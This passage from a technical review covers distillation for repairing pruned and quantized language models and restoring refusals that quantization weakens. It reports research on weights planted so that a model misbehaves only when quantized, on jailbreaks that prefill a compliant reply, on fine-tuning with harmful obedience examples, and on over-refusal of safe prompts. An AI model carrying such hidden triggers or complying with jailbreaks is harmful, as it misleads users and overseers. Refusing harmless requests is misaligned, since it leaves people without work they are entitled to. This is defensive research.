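Quantization keeps a model's architecture, so the original model is the natural teacher. Pruning complicates the choice because it removes parts of the network. A developer who wants a model with fewer parameters and four-bit weights usually prunes first, retrains the pruned model in 16 bits to recover as much of its lost ability as possible, and then quantizes it. The quantized student can then learn from either the original model or the retrained 16-bit model, which shares its architecture.

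### A teacher from before pruning

In *Quantization-Aware Healing*, Ryskulov, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) at Multiverse Computing used the original model as the teacher. They halved OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B to 60 billion parameters with a proprietary method. They then repaired the smaller model in 16 bits by distilling from the 120B model, converted it to the four-bit format MXFP4, and distilled from the 120B model again while simulating the rounding.

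One argument for using the original model as the teacher, instead of the recovered 16-bit model, is that the recovered model only approximates the original and has already lost some of its abilities, so a student that copied it would be limited to that lower level. The original has a different architecture from the student, but this doesn't matter when the loss compares only output probabilities.

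The loss is forward KL alone, as in QAD. To save memory and computation, they ran the teacher over the training text once and stored only its 100 highest logits at each position. The second distillation took 400 steps of 64 sequences, each up to 32,000 tokens long, for a total of at most about 0.8 billion tokens. The teacher isn't strictly full-precision, because OpenAI released most of GPT-OSS's weights in MXFP4. It has twice as many parameters as the student but about the same precision.

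| Benchmark | Original, 120B | Recovered, 60B, 16-bit | Student, 60B, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 80.0 | 70.7 | 76.3 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 50.0 | 35.3 | 42.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 78.0 | 74.0 | 73.8 |

The student matched or beat the recovered 16-bit 60B model on seven of nine benchmarks. It scored higher than the 120B model only on LiveCodeBench, by 66.5 to 66.0, which Ryskulov and colleagues call a tie. An appendix to their paper gives the 120B model higher scores, 68.7 on LiveCodeBench and 72.7 on GPQA-Diamond, which would put the student about two and five points behind. Tiene, García-Ferrero and colleagues make a bolder claim in the title of their blog post about the method, that the four-bit model "outperforms its full-precision original". This is true only if "original" means the recovered 60B model.

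The win over the 16-bit model doesn't show that four-bit weights are better, because the student had 400 more steps of distillation. A fair comparison would give the 16-bit model the same extra training. They also didn't try the recovered model as the teacher, so their main argument remains untested, as they acknowledge. In Nvidia's one comparison, using a larger teacher worked slightly worse than using the student's own original model.

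One comparison of distillation with cross-entropy training used a 9-billion-parameter model pruned from GPT-OSS 20B. Distillation reached its best average score, 54.9, after about 100 steps and stayed within two points of it through step 1,200. Cross-entropy training took about 700 steps to reach 54.6 and then fell to about 36. The peaks are practically equal, so distillation's advantage here is that it's faster and doesn't need to be stopped at the right moment.

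Differences of a few points between these single runs mean little. In a separate set of cross-entropy runs on a student of the 120B model, the best GPQA-Diamond score was 65.2 with one library for spreading training across GPUs and 73.7 with another. The higher score exceeds distillation's 67.4, although Ryskulov and colleagues picked the best checkpoint for each benchmark in those cross-entropy runs.

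### An earlier checkpoint as the teacher

Fine-tuning can also damage a model, and the obvious teacher for repairing it is the model as it was before fine-tuning. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes an attempt to build an assistant that knew the company's internal documents. Training Qwen3-8B on the documents taught it the facts but damaged its ability to follow instructions. Mixing in 30 percent chat data, with replies written by Qwen3-8B itself, prevented most of the damage, but no mixture prevented all of it.

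| Model | Company knowledge (%) | Instruction following (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18 | 85 |
| Trained on documents only | 43 | 45 |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
| The same, then distilled from the original | 41 | 83 |

In the last step, the damaged model answered general chat prompts, and training reduced the reverse KL divergence between its token probabilities and those of the teacher, the frozen original model. This step used no company documents. The teacher scored only 18 percent on company knowledge, but the student's score didn't fall, probably because the chat prompts weren't about the company and so never trained the student to match the teacher's poor answers on that subject. The student's score rose from 36 to 41 percent, which may mean that it became better at answering questions about facts it had already learned.

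However, the teacher's weaknesses sometimes pass to the student. In *Self-Distillation as a Performance Recovery Mechanism for LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions and then on tool use, which made it forget much of the science. They repaired it with two different teachers, again using reverse KL on the student's own text.

| Model | Science (%) | Tool use (%) |
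|---|---|---|
| After science training | 60.0 | 19.6 |
| After tool-use training | 37.9 | 64.9 |
| Repaired, original model as teacher | 61.5 | 66.0 |
| Repaired, science-trained model as teacher | 65.5 | 57.7 |

The science-trained teacher restored more of the student's science ability, but it was poor at tool use, and the student's tool-use score fell by about seven points. This is a single run, and the tool-use test has only 97 questions, so the drop amounts to seven answers. Still, it suggests that a student can pick up a teacher's weaknesses even on prompts that weren't used in the distillation.

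Both repaired models scored higher on science than the science-trained model. A quantized model also outscored its original after repair. Rounding Gemma-4-12B to four bits lowered its science score from 52.7 to 51.1, and distillation from the 16-bit original then raised it to 59.2. A perfect copy of the teacher would have scored 52.7, so the training must have done more than repair the damage. Liu, Chen and colleagues say their method relies on the teacher's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. If the teacher's prompts include worked examples that the student's don't, distillation would also teach the task.

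Ordinary fine-tuning raised the four-bit model's science score even further, to 62.3, and its tool-use score to 67.0, compared with 51.6 for the original. High scores on the trained task are therefore poor evidence of repair. Abilities outside that task are more informative. When they removed half of Gemma-4-12B's weights, its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.6 to 55.2. Training the pruned model on tool use then gave these MMLU scores:

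| Training method | What the method anchors to | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Nothing | 54.0 |
| Learning without Forgetting | Pruned model's outputs | 56.0 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Pruned model's weights | 57.3 |
| Self-distillation | Original model's outputs | 62.7 |

Anchoring the student to the pruned model can preserve only the abilities that survived pruning. The original model still has the abilities the student lost, which probably explains much of the difference. But on science data, ordinary fine-tuning reached 60.4 and self-distillation 60.1, so the training data also matters.

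Simpler methods sometimes matched or beat self-distillation. After Qwen3.5-9B had learned science and then tool use, self-distillation brought its science score to 62.5 on average over three runs, ordinary fine-tuning to 62.9, and conventional distillation with forward KL to 60.6. Retraining on a mixture that included old data gave 66.2. In a harder test, the model was trained on tool use, science, code and mathematics in turn, then trained again to restore tool use. Fine-tuning lowered the tool-use score from 70.1 to 56.7 and the coding score from 58.7 to zero, because the model stopped writing code in the right format. Both kinds of distillation avoided this.

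### Errors that fixed text doesn't correct

Much of the distillation described so far uses fixed text. A bad prediction doesn't affect the next prediction, because every prefix (the text before the token being predicted) comes from the dataset.

In use, the student's own tokens form the prefix. After an arithmetic error that the teacher would almost never make, the student continues from a prefix unlike any in its training data. This makes another error more likely, which would take the prefix even further from that data.

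A student can do well on short answers and badly on long ones partly because each token is another chance to leave the kind of text it trained on. If that chance is 1 in 1,000 per token and the student never returns, the probability that it is still on familiar text is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 percent, after 500 tokens and about 2 percent after 4,000. Real models sometimes recover from mistakes, so this calculation overstates the problem.

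On-policy distillation trains the student on prefixes from its own text. Reverse KL over whole passages requires these prefixes because it averages over passages the student writes, whereas forward KL averages over passages the teacher writes.

In an example of this feedback from Thinking Machines, a student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher's probabilities strongly penalised the tokens that began the mistaken reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the text before it. Feedback at every token can therefore show where an answer went wrong, which a single mark for the whole answer can't.

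Training a model on its own text isn't enough by itself to preserve its abilities. When Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own responses with the ordinary next-token loss, its instruction following got worse. They suggest that every batch is a finite sample that differs a little from the model's true distribution, so each update changes the model slightly. The stored responses then no longer match what the model would generate. On-policy distillation generates new text as the student changes, and the frozen teacher keeps the target fixed.

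### On-policy distillation at two and three bits

Below four bits, rounding damages models badly enough for these effects to become obvious. Zheng, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Right on Q*, tested on-policy distillation on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, whose weights they stored in two or three bits. Activations stayed in 16 bits. Their method, OnQ, works as follows:

1. They round the weights and calibrate the student one transformer block at a time, adjusting each block's weights and scales so that its output resembles the original block's. Without this step, the two-bit models produce almost nothing useful.
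2. The student generates one response to each of 128 prompts on mathematics, code, science and general instructions, using its rounded weights.
3. The frozen 16-bit original processes the same responses and computes its own next-token probabilities at every position, including positions after a mistake.
4. A divergence between the two sets of probabilities, averaged over all the response tokens, updates the student's high-precision weights and its scales.
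5. The updated student generates new responses, and the cycle repeats for 300 or 400 steps.

Early in training, the student's text is poor. In responses from the calibrated two-bit, 1.7-billion-parameter model, repeated tokens made up 6.7 percent of the first 4,000 or so tokens and 21.1 percent of the text beyond about 8,000. Zheng and colleagues therefore limited responses to 4,096 tokens for the first 50 steps and 8,192 for the next 50, then allowed 16,384. By step 100, about 1 percent of tokens were repeats.

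Their divergence, called Dynamic KL, mixes the two directions separately for each token:

Dynamic KL = sum over tokens of [α × teacher × ln(teacher ÷ student) + (1 − α) × student × ln(student ÷ teacher)]

α = teacher ÷ (teacher + student)

When the student gives a token too little probability, α is above one half and forward KL counts for more. When the student gives it too much, reverse KL counts for more. Substituting α into the formula reduces it to

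sum over tokens of (teacher − student) × ln(teacher ÷ student)

which is simply forward KL plus reverse KL. For the three-token example used earlier to compare the two directions, this gives 0.085 + 0.092, or 0.177 nats. Dynamic KL differs from the plain sum only in its gradient, because training treats α as a constant. A token that the student has almost lost gets nearly the full forward gradient, which can restore it, and a token that the teacher considers nearly impossible gets mostly the reverse gradient.

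Zheng and colleagues tested whether this helps by examining tokens whose probability was wrong by a factor of at least 20 and checking whether one small gradient step on the logits moved that probability toward the teacher's.

| Error in the student | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Dynamic KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability far too low | 99.7% | 70.9% | 95.1% |
| Probability far too high | 75.1% | 86.3% | 84.7% |

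Even forward KL, which always moves a token's logit in the right direction, sometimes moves its probability the wrong way. Probabilities have to sum to one, so larger changes to other logits can outweigh the correction.

They compared OnQ with three methods that train on fixed responses. The scores below are averages over nine benchmarks covering mathematics, code, science, general knowledge and instruction following.

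| Student | 16-bit original | Calibration only | Best fixed-text method | OnQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, 3 bits | 67.6 | 54.6 | 57.4 | 60.8 |
| 1.7B, 2 bits | 67.6 | 23.4 | 40.8 | 45.2 |
| 4B, 3 bits | 79.9 | 72.7 | 74.2 | 76.3 |
| 4B, 2 bits | 79.9 | 43.0 | 53.3 | 65.0 |
| 8B, 3 bits | 81.8 | 75.6 | 77.8 | 79.2 |
| 8B, 2 bits | 81.8 | 50.1 | 60.4 | 70.7 |

The largest gains were mostly on tasks with long answers. On AIME problems from 2024 to 2026, the two-bit 4-billion-parameter model scored 34.8 with OnQ and 18.9 with the best fixed-text method. The original model scored 70.4, about twice the OnQ score.

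OnQ also reduced a common failure, getting stuck repeating the same text. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model at two bits, this happened on 2.4 percent of questions in MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, compared with 11.4 to 54.0 percent for the fixed-text methods. Good reference answers rarely contain loops, so a student trained on fixed text has seen few examples of how to get out of one.

The main comparison changes several things at once, including the prompts and the loss. A smaller experiment on the two-bit 1.7-billion-parameter model separates their effects better. In it, all three students started from the same calibrated model and trained on the same number of response tokens.

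| Text and loss | MATH-500 | HumanEval+ (code) | MMLU-Redux (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text, forward KL | 59.0 | 39.6 | 52.3 |
| Fixed text, Dynamic KL | 61.0 | 42.1 | 52.7 |
| Student's text, Dynamic KL | 69.4 | 48.8 | 55.8 |

The direction of the divergence seems to matter less than the source of the text. Changing the loss added at most 2.4 points, while changing the text added up to 8.4. The on-policy run also used different prompts, and the fixed responses were cut off at 8,192 tokens, so the source of the text may not account for the whole gain. In another experiment, where every student trained on text it generated, students scored 67.2 on MATH-500 with Dynamic KL, 66.2 with forward KL and 63.0 with reverse KL.

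That second experiment used only mathematics prompts, and HumanEval+ scores rose only from 3.7 to 11.0 with Dynamic KL. On-policy text covers the student's errors only on the kinds of prompts the student receives, so the choice of prompts still matters.

*UniCompress* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller gain from on-policy text in repairing a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model whose language network had two-bit weights. The tasks, which included classifying a person's posture and choosing the next tap on a phone screen, have short answers, so errors have little room to accumulate. Plain GPTQ averaged 58.5 percent, training on fixed text 91.4, training on the student's text 91.9, and training on both 92.8, compared with 93.7 for the teacher.

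On-policy distillation also takes more compute per token. Ryskulov and colleagues could store the teacher's probabilities once and reuse them, but on-policy text changes at every step, so the student must generate text and the teacher must run throughout training.

### Internal changes behind matching outputs

Neither kind of text tells training how the student should arrive at its probabilities. Tu and colleagues, who found that QAD changed the last layer of Nemotron 3 Nano much more than rounding had, measured this with centered kernel alignment (CKA). They ran the same tokens through both models and recorded each layer's activations as a matrix with one row per token. After subtracting the average row, they computed

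CKA = ‖SᵀT‖² ÷ (‖SᵀS‖ × ‖TᵀT‖)

where S and T are the student's and teacher's matrices and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Rotating or uniformly scaling all of one model's activations doesn't change the score.

Large internal changes can have little effect on KL. Earlier layers can rearrange their activations as long as later layers compensate. Even in the last layer, a change that affects only very unlikely tokens barely alters KL.

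The loss term they added to QAD penalises low similarity in every block, with a weight that training sets automatically:

total loss = KL + w × mismatch, where w = KL ÷ mismatch

Training recalculates w at each step so that the two terms always have the same value, and treats w as a constant when computing gradients. This removes the need to choose a λ, but the fixed balance may not be the best one. On Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the penalty raised last-layer similarity from 0.86 to 0.97 and the GPQA-Diamond score from 59.5 to 61.1. It added 0.5 percent to training time and 7 percent to peak memory. On Nemotron 3 Nano, the GPQA-Diamond score stayed at 72.7.

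Liu, Chen and colleagues ran the opposite experiment, penalising similarity during repair. For the four-bit Gemma-4-12B, the heavier penalty lowered last-layer similarity on science questions from 0.87 to 0.12. The divergence from the teacher during training rose only from 0.103 to 0.111, but the gain in science accuracy shrank from 8.1 points to 2.2. This strongly supports the idea that two students can match the teacher's outputs about equally well in training and still differ in ability. However, the result comes from one run, and forcing a model away from its teacher may do other harm. Over three runs with the four-bit Qwen3.5-9B, the average gain fell only from 8.3 to 6.7 points.

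Pruned models don't show the same relationship. After 40 percent of Gemma-4-12B's weights were removed, distillation raised its science score from 42.4 to 45.8, while similarity barely changed, from 0.856 to 0.851. A pruned network may have to compute its answers differently because it no longer has all the parts the teacher uses.

### Penalising distance from clean weights

Anchoring a model's weights is a more direct way to preserve its internals. In *Anchor-Guided Repair*, Rohan, Khan and colleagues (2026) repair open-weight models that an attacker has damaged by adding random noise or reducing their precision. They retrain the damaged model on clean text with an ordinary language-modelling loss, plus a penalty on the distance between its weights and those of a clean reference model. They report that repaired models were consistently more stable and performed better than the attacked ones.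 According to a thesis on the same method, *Anchor-guided repair* (2026), the repaired models remained slightly below the clean baseline.

The method's main limitation is that it needs clean weights. Someone with a clean copy of the same model can undo a noise attack by using that copy. The penalty makes more sense when the reference is a closely related model, and the thesis does describe the reference as a clean baseline adapted to the task.

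A small distance from the original weights is also a poor goal for quantization. With fixed scales, rounding each weight to the nearest available value already minimizes that distance, yet the model can still perform poorly. Zheng and colleagues found that a two-bit version of the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 averaged 3.9 after simple rounding and 23.4 after calibration, which matches each block's output instead of its weights. When pruning has changed the shape of the network, as in Multiverse's 60-billion-parameter model, the student and the original no longer have matching weights to compare, but the student can still be anchored to the original's outputs.

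## Restoring refusals that quantization has weakened

Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests through safety training, which usually comes late in their development. Quantization can weaken those refusals while leaving the model fluent and useful, so tests of general ability can miss the damage.

### Refusals and quality can change separately

*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often quantized versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct complied with harmful requests from the AdvBench collection. Before quantization, Llama complied with 0.3 percent of the requests and Gemma with 9.2 percent.

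Three of the quantization methods they tested include some training. AQLM fine-tunes the model after rounding it, LLM-QAT trains all the weights through simulated rounding, and QLoRA trains small add-on matrices on top of the rounded weights. They ran each method on ordinary chat, on ten examples that teach unconditional obedience, and on ten harmful requests with harmful answers. The four-bit models then complied with these percentages of harmful requests:

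| Model | Method | Ordinary chat | Obedience examples | Harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | AQLM | 18.5 | 75.5 | 77.4 |
| | LLM-QAT | 16.9 | 82.9 | 71.2 |
| | QLoRA | 42.3 | 83.4 | 85.3 |
| Gemma | AQLM | 25.3 | 69.9 | 55.4 |
| | LLM-QAT | 20.7 | 68.4 | 52.9 |
| | QLoRA | 39.4 | 68.6 | 61.3 |

General quality changed much less. Llama's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, was 6.65 before quantization and between 6.40 and 6.71 afterwards. Its win rate against an older model on AlpacaEval fell from 71.4 percent to between 63.9 and 66.5 percent.

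Rounding probably caused only part of this damage. After training on ordinary chat, the 8-bit Llama models complied with 15.1 to 41.7 percent of requests, almost as many as the 4-bit models, although 8-bit rounding changes a model very little. Fine-tuning the unrounded Llama on the ten harmful examples raised its compliance to 50 percent. Chen, Zhang and colleagues don't give a figure for the unrounded model after training on ordinary chat, which would have separated the effect of rounding from that of training. Below four bits, the effect of rounding is clearer. With LLM-QAT, compliance rose from 16.9 percent at four bits to 25.4 percent at three and 36.9 percent at two.

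Four-bit Llama quantized with AWQ, which rounds a model without fine-tuning it, had a compliance rate of 42.4 percent in a test that varied the sampling settings to make refusals fail. The original model's rate in the same test was 25.1 percent. The increase was therefore about 17 points, much less than a comparison with the original's usual rate of 0.3 percent would suggest.

In a larger audit, *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested 51 combinations of model and number format. In nine of them, text quality improved or fell by no more than two points while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. The worst was a GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-1B. Seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ models showed this pattern, but Q4_K_M, a popular format of roughly four bits, never changed the refusal rate by more than 2.7 points.

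Other measurements show no loss of safety after quantization. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports that Gemma-7B-Instruct gave safe answers to 92.9 percent of English jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around refusals) before quantization, 93.7 percent after AWQ and 93.4 percent after GPTQ. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) found that refusal, instruction following and resistance to deceptive requests degraded independently of one another in Qwen3-4B.

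Rounding can also make a model refuse more. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0 percent of jailbreak prompts in 16 bits and 34.8 percent in four. But when Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant reply, Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content in 24.2 percent of cases in four bits, up from 18.0 percent in 16.

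To find out why, Kaya replaced the rounding error with random errors of the same size. These moved compliance up or down by several points, but the average shift was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real error reversed the estimated shift. The direction of the change therefore seems to depend on the exact pattern of rounding errors, which differs from one quantized version to the next.

Kaya also built a version of Llama-3.2-3B with half the rounding error. On replies to harmless prompts, its loss differed from the original's by only 0.005 nats per token, but its compliance with jailbreaks had already fallen by 5.8 points. So close agreement on harmless text doesn't show that refusals are unchanged.

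### A teacher that already refuses

A full-precision teacher is well suited to restoring refusals because the original model already has the wanted behaviour. If the original refuses a request and its quantized copy complies, training the copy to match the original also restores the refusal, so the anchor term and the repair loss push the copy toward the same behaviour.

The formula from the first section, q = λp ÷ (1 + λ), shows that little conflict remains. The original Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 0.3 percent of AdvBench requests, so p is 0.003. The best student would comply with 0.15 percent when λ is 1 and 0.27 percent when λ is 10, and would never exceed 0.3 percent at any λ. For Gemma the ceiling is 9.2 percent, because a large λ also preserves the original model's failures.

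The simplest repair would be quantization-aware distillation on a calibration set that includes harmful requests. The three methods below use the original model, or its internal activations, in other ways.

### Learning from the original's answers

Chen, Zhang and colleagues propose a repair called Q-resafe, which uses text from the original model instead of probabilities. The original and quantized models answer the same prompts. The original's answer is used as the preferred response and the quantized model's as the rejected one, so nobody has to label the pairs by hand.

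Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the student on these pairs. It raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, both measured relative to a frozen reference model:

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(student(preferred) ÷ reference(preferred)) − ln(student(rejected) ÷ reference(rejected))])

Here σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Before training, the student equals the reference, so the bracket is zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. Suppose training raises the log probability of the preferred response by 20 nats and lowers that of the rejected response by 30 nats. With β at 0.01, the value Chen, Zhang and colleagues list, the loss falls to 0.474.

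DPO discourages the student from moving far from a reference model, and β sets how strongly, much as λ does for an explicit anchor. In Q-resafe, the reference is the quantized model before repair. The original full-precision model supplies the behaviour to restore, while the implicit anchor keeps the student close to the quantized model to preserve its general abilities.

Unlike a KL loss, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses widens, even if the student has already passed the original model. It also treats the original's answer as better even when both are good.

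To limit the changes, Q-resafe updates only the weights it scores as most critical to safety. The score is the size of a weight multiplied by the gradient of the loss on a response, which estimates how much that response depends on the weight. Training recalculates the scores periodically. Chen, Zhang and colleagues varied the share of weights they updated in a four-bit Llama, using ordinary chat prompts:

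| Weights updated | Harmful compliance (%) | MT-Bench | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2 | 6.4 | – |
| 20% | 13.9 | 6.6 | 0.5 |
| 40% | 5.5 | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| 60% | 1.8 | 7.1 | 1.2 |
| 100% | 1.6 | 7.3 | 2.1 |

Q-resafe selected 60 percent of the weights to update, which is not a small set. Selecting weights saved computing time but didn't protect general quality in this test, since updating all of them gave the highest MT-Bench score. Most of the safety gain seems to come from DPO. On a model quantized with LLM-QAT, DPO without selection reduced compliance to 1.5 percent and Q-resafe reduced it to 1.6 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for ordinary fine-tuning.

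The repaired four-bit Llama scored 69.7 on AlpacaEval, 1.7 points below the original. The repaired Gemma complied with 10.1 percent of requests, compared with 9.2 percent for the original. The method was less successful when the calibration data contained the ten harmful examples, though still far better than the alternatives. In that case, Llama complied with 13.5 percent of requests and Gemma with 10.4 percent, and both scored about three points below the originals on AlpacaEval.

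### Safety in the quantization objective

*Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) criticizes Q-resafe for repairing the model after quantization while leaving the objective that damaged it unchanged. It adds that Q-resafe needs curated data and gives up some of the efficiency of quantization. The efficiency criticism is partly right, because the version of Q-resafe for AWQ keeps safety-critical weights in 16 bits. The data criticism is weaker, since Q-resafe generates its preference pairs automatically and works with ordinary chat prompts.

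Their alternative, first called Alignment-Aware Quantization and now Contrastive Alignment Quantization (CAQ), builds safety into the rounding step. It inserts a matrix T and its inverse between a layer's weights and activations:

weights × activations = (weights × T) × (T⁻¹ × activations)

The output is identical in full precision, but some choices of T make both factors easier to round. CAQ freezes the weights and trains only these transformations, using two reference models. One is the safety-trained chat model, and the other is the pre-trained model from which it was made. The loss is

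loss = KL(chat ‖ quantized) − α × KL(pre-trained ‖ quantized)

The first term pulls the quantized model towards the chat model, using a divergence over only the 500 tokens most probable under the chat model. The second term pushes the quantized model away from the pre-trained model, on the assumption that lost safety training looks like a return to earlier behaviour. Its divergence covers the 500 tokens whose probabilities differ most between the chat and pre-trained models. CAQ rescales the probabilities within each group of tokens to sum to one.

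The push can carry the student past the chat model. Over the full vocabulary, the loss equals, up to a constant,

−sum over tokens of (chat − α × pre-trained) × ln(quantized)

Suppose the chat model gives a refusing token a probability of 0.7 and a complying token 0.3, while the pre-trained model gives them 0.4 and 0.6. With α at 0.25, the loss is lowest when the quantized model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, so it refuses more often than the chat model. With α at 0.75, the loss has no minimum, because it keeps falling as the complying token's probability approaches zero.

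In this example, the full-vocabulary loss at α = 1 is not lowest when the quantized and chat models match exactly, contrary to what Wee and colleagues argue. Their own experiment is consistent with this. At α = 1, the full-vocabulary version raised the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B (the exponential of its average loss per token) above 69,000, while the version limited to 500 tokens kept it at 8.43. They used α = 0.75 for the main results.

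CAQ builds on OSTQuant, which trains similar transformations without the push. Both stored weights and activations in four bits. Below, safety means accuracy on SafetyBench, and general ability means average accuracy on eleven other tasks.

| Model | Measure | 16-bit original | OSTQuant | CAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Safety | 62.6 | 57.5 | 60.1 |
| | General ability | 68.0 | 65.3 | 65.5 |
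| Llama-2-7B | Safety | 50.0 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
| | General ability | 62.3 | 60.2 | 59.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | Safety | 69.4 | 66.5 | 66.8 |
| | General ability | 68.7 | 67.0 | 66.4 |

CAQ recovered about half of the safety score that OSTQuant lost on Llama-3.1-8B, but only a tenth on Qwen2-7B. It also scored about a point lower than OSTQuant on general ability for two of the three models.

Even the largest improvement calls for some caution. Ordinary KL in the same framework scored 58.0 for safety on Llama-3.1-8B, 2.1 points below CAQ. Wee and colleagues used SafetyBench to choose α, and changing it from 0.75 to 0.5 lowered CAQ's score by 2.0 points. SafetyBench tests whether a model can identify safe answers, not whether it refuses harmful requests. Wee and colleagues also measured Qwen2-7B's compliance with AdvBench requests and report that CAQ did best there too.

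The calibration set in this comparison was 128 samples of Wikipedia text, which would rarely require a refusal, so the comparison doesn't show that KL is inadequate for restoring refusals. A KL loss on harmful requests might do considerably better.

### Different losses for benign and malicious inputs

The third method repairs a model's safety during quantization, after fine-tuning has weakened it. In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned chat models on datasets that included some harmful examples. The fine-tuned models had useful new skills but weaker refusals, so copying all their behaviour would have preserved that weakness.

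They first trained a linear classifier on each layer of the chat model, before fine-tuning, to separate the activations of benign and malicious prompts. The classifiers were more than 90 percent accurate in every layer. Fine-tuning brought the two groups of activations closer together, and the model then treated malicious prompts more like benign ones.

Q-realign adjusts the scaling and clipping of weights and activations during quantization. It applies a different loss to each kind of prompt:

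benign prompt: ‖full-precision layer output − quantized layer output‖²

malicious prompt: λ × ln(1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

The quantized activation is h, and w and b define the boundary the classifier learned. The benign loss preserves the fine-tuned model's computation. The malicious loss pushes activations further onto the malicious side of the boundary, where the earlier model tended to refuse. Here λ multiplies the repair term, whereas elsewhere it has multiplied the anchor term.

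Tan and colleagues acknowledge that preserving activations conflicts with moving them. Using separate prompts for each aim removes the direct conflict. The benign teacher here is the fine-tuned model, and the earlier chat model provides only the boundaries.

They tested this with 8-bit weights and activations on models fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, with one harmful example in ten. The harmful score is the percentage of malicious prompts that received a harmful answer.

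| Model | Harmful score before | Harmful score after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 44.2 | 8.7 | 48.3 | 47.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67.1 | 4.0 | 68.8 | 66.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.4 | 5.8 | 74.3 | 72.8 |

The method used 150 malicious and 50 benign calibration prompts, and took about 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card for a 7-billion-parameter model. With 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, Llama's harmful score was 13.6 and its MMLU score was 45.4.

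When both weights and activations were quantized to four bits, the harmful score fell to 2.9, but MMLU also fell to 28.4 and the answers became less coherent. Tan and colleagues rightly consider the low harmful score meaningless. Calibrating only on malicious prompts had a similar effect, because nothing preserved the model's ordinary behaviour. A low rate of harmful answers is evidence of restored refusals only if the model can still answer harmless questions well.

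### Models that misbehave only after quantization

Some models behave normally in full precision and misbehave only when quantized, because someone altered their weights to cause this. The full-precision version of such a model is a suitable reference despite its untrusted source, as long as its own behaviour is harmless.

Seo, Park and Park (2026), in *ReQOR*, use it without any malicious examples. They run benign prompts through the quantized model and, at each linear layer, feed the same input to both the full-precision and the quantized weights. This isolates the error that the layer itself adds from errors that earlier layers have passed on. They then find the main directions in which the two outputs differ and restore the full-precision result along them:

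repaired output = quantized output + (full-precision output − quantized output) × P

The matrix P keeps only the chosen directions. Because the layers are linear, two small matrices can store the correction, so the full-precision model isn't needed at inference. Using 32 directions per layer increased memory use by about 3.2 percent.

A simpler defence, QVec, changes the weights before rounding. Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, subtract a multiple of the expected rounding error:

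corrected weights = weights − α × (rounded weights − weights)

They then quantize the corrected weights. The method needs no training. When they have examples of the misbehaviour, they choose α by measuring it, but a defender may not know what misbehaviour to look for.

Seo and colleagues compared these defences on Qwen2.5-3B after planting the misbehaviour in three different ways. They also included L²QER, a method for recovering the accuracy lost to rounding. The ranges cover the three cases.

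| Version | Harmful compliance (%) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 0.0–14.9 | 64.4 |
| Quantized | 82.0–88.2 | 60.7 |
| L²QER | 42.7–53.1 | 63.4 |
| QVec | 0.0–4.2 | 55.2 |
| ReQOR, all directions | 0.0–3.8 | 63.7 |
| ReQOR, 32 directions | 0.0–5.3 | 62.4 |

L²QER and ReQOR recovered nearly the same general accuracy, but L²QER left the model complying with about half the harmful requests. QVec stopped the misbehaviour but lowered MMLU accuracy by 4.9 to 11.4 points across four models, relative to the undefended quantized model. Yang and colleagues had reported little loss in their own tests.

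### What refusal training costs

When the original model doesn't refuse reliably, a developer has to train refusals into it, which can damage other abilities. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax on reasoning as the drop in a model's reasoning performance from its level before safety training.

The loss of reasoning accuracy depends heavily on the training examples. *Safety Tax* (2025) trained the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model s1.1 separately on two safety datasets. Training on SafeChain, whose answers include a chain of reasoning, reduced average reasoning accuracy by 7.09 percent. Training on DirectRefusal, whose answers refuse almost at once, reduced it by 30.91 percent but made the model safer. One explanation is that training on very short answers discourages the long reasoning that hard problems need.

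The other possible drawback is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Kaya tested three safety-trained chat models on 250 safe prompts from XSTest, many of which sound dangerous. At 16-bit precision, the models fully or partly refused 17 to 26 percent of them. Kaya didn't test the models before safety training, so these rates don't isolate its effect, but a faithful copy would preserve them. Four-bit rounding lowered Qwen2.5-3B's refusals of safe prompts by 6.4 percentage points, though the drop may be due to chance. Matching the original exactly would bring those unnecessary refusals back.

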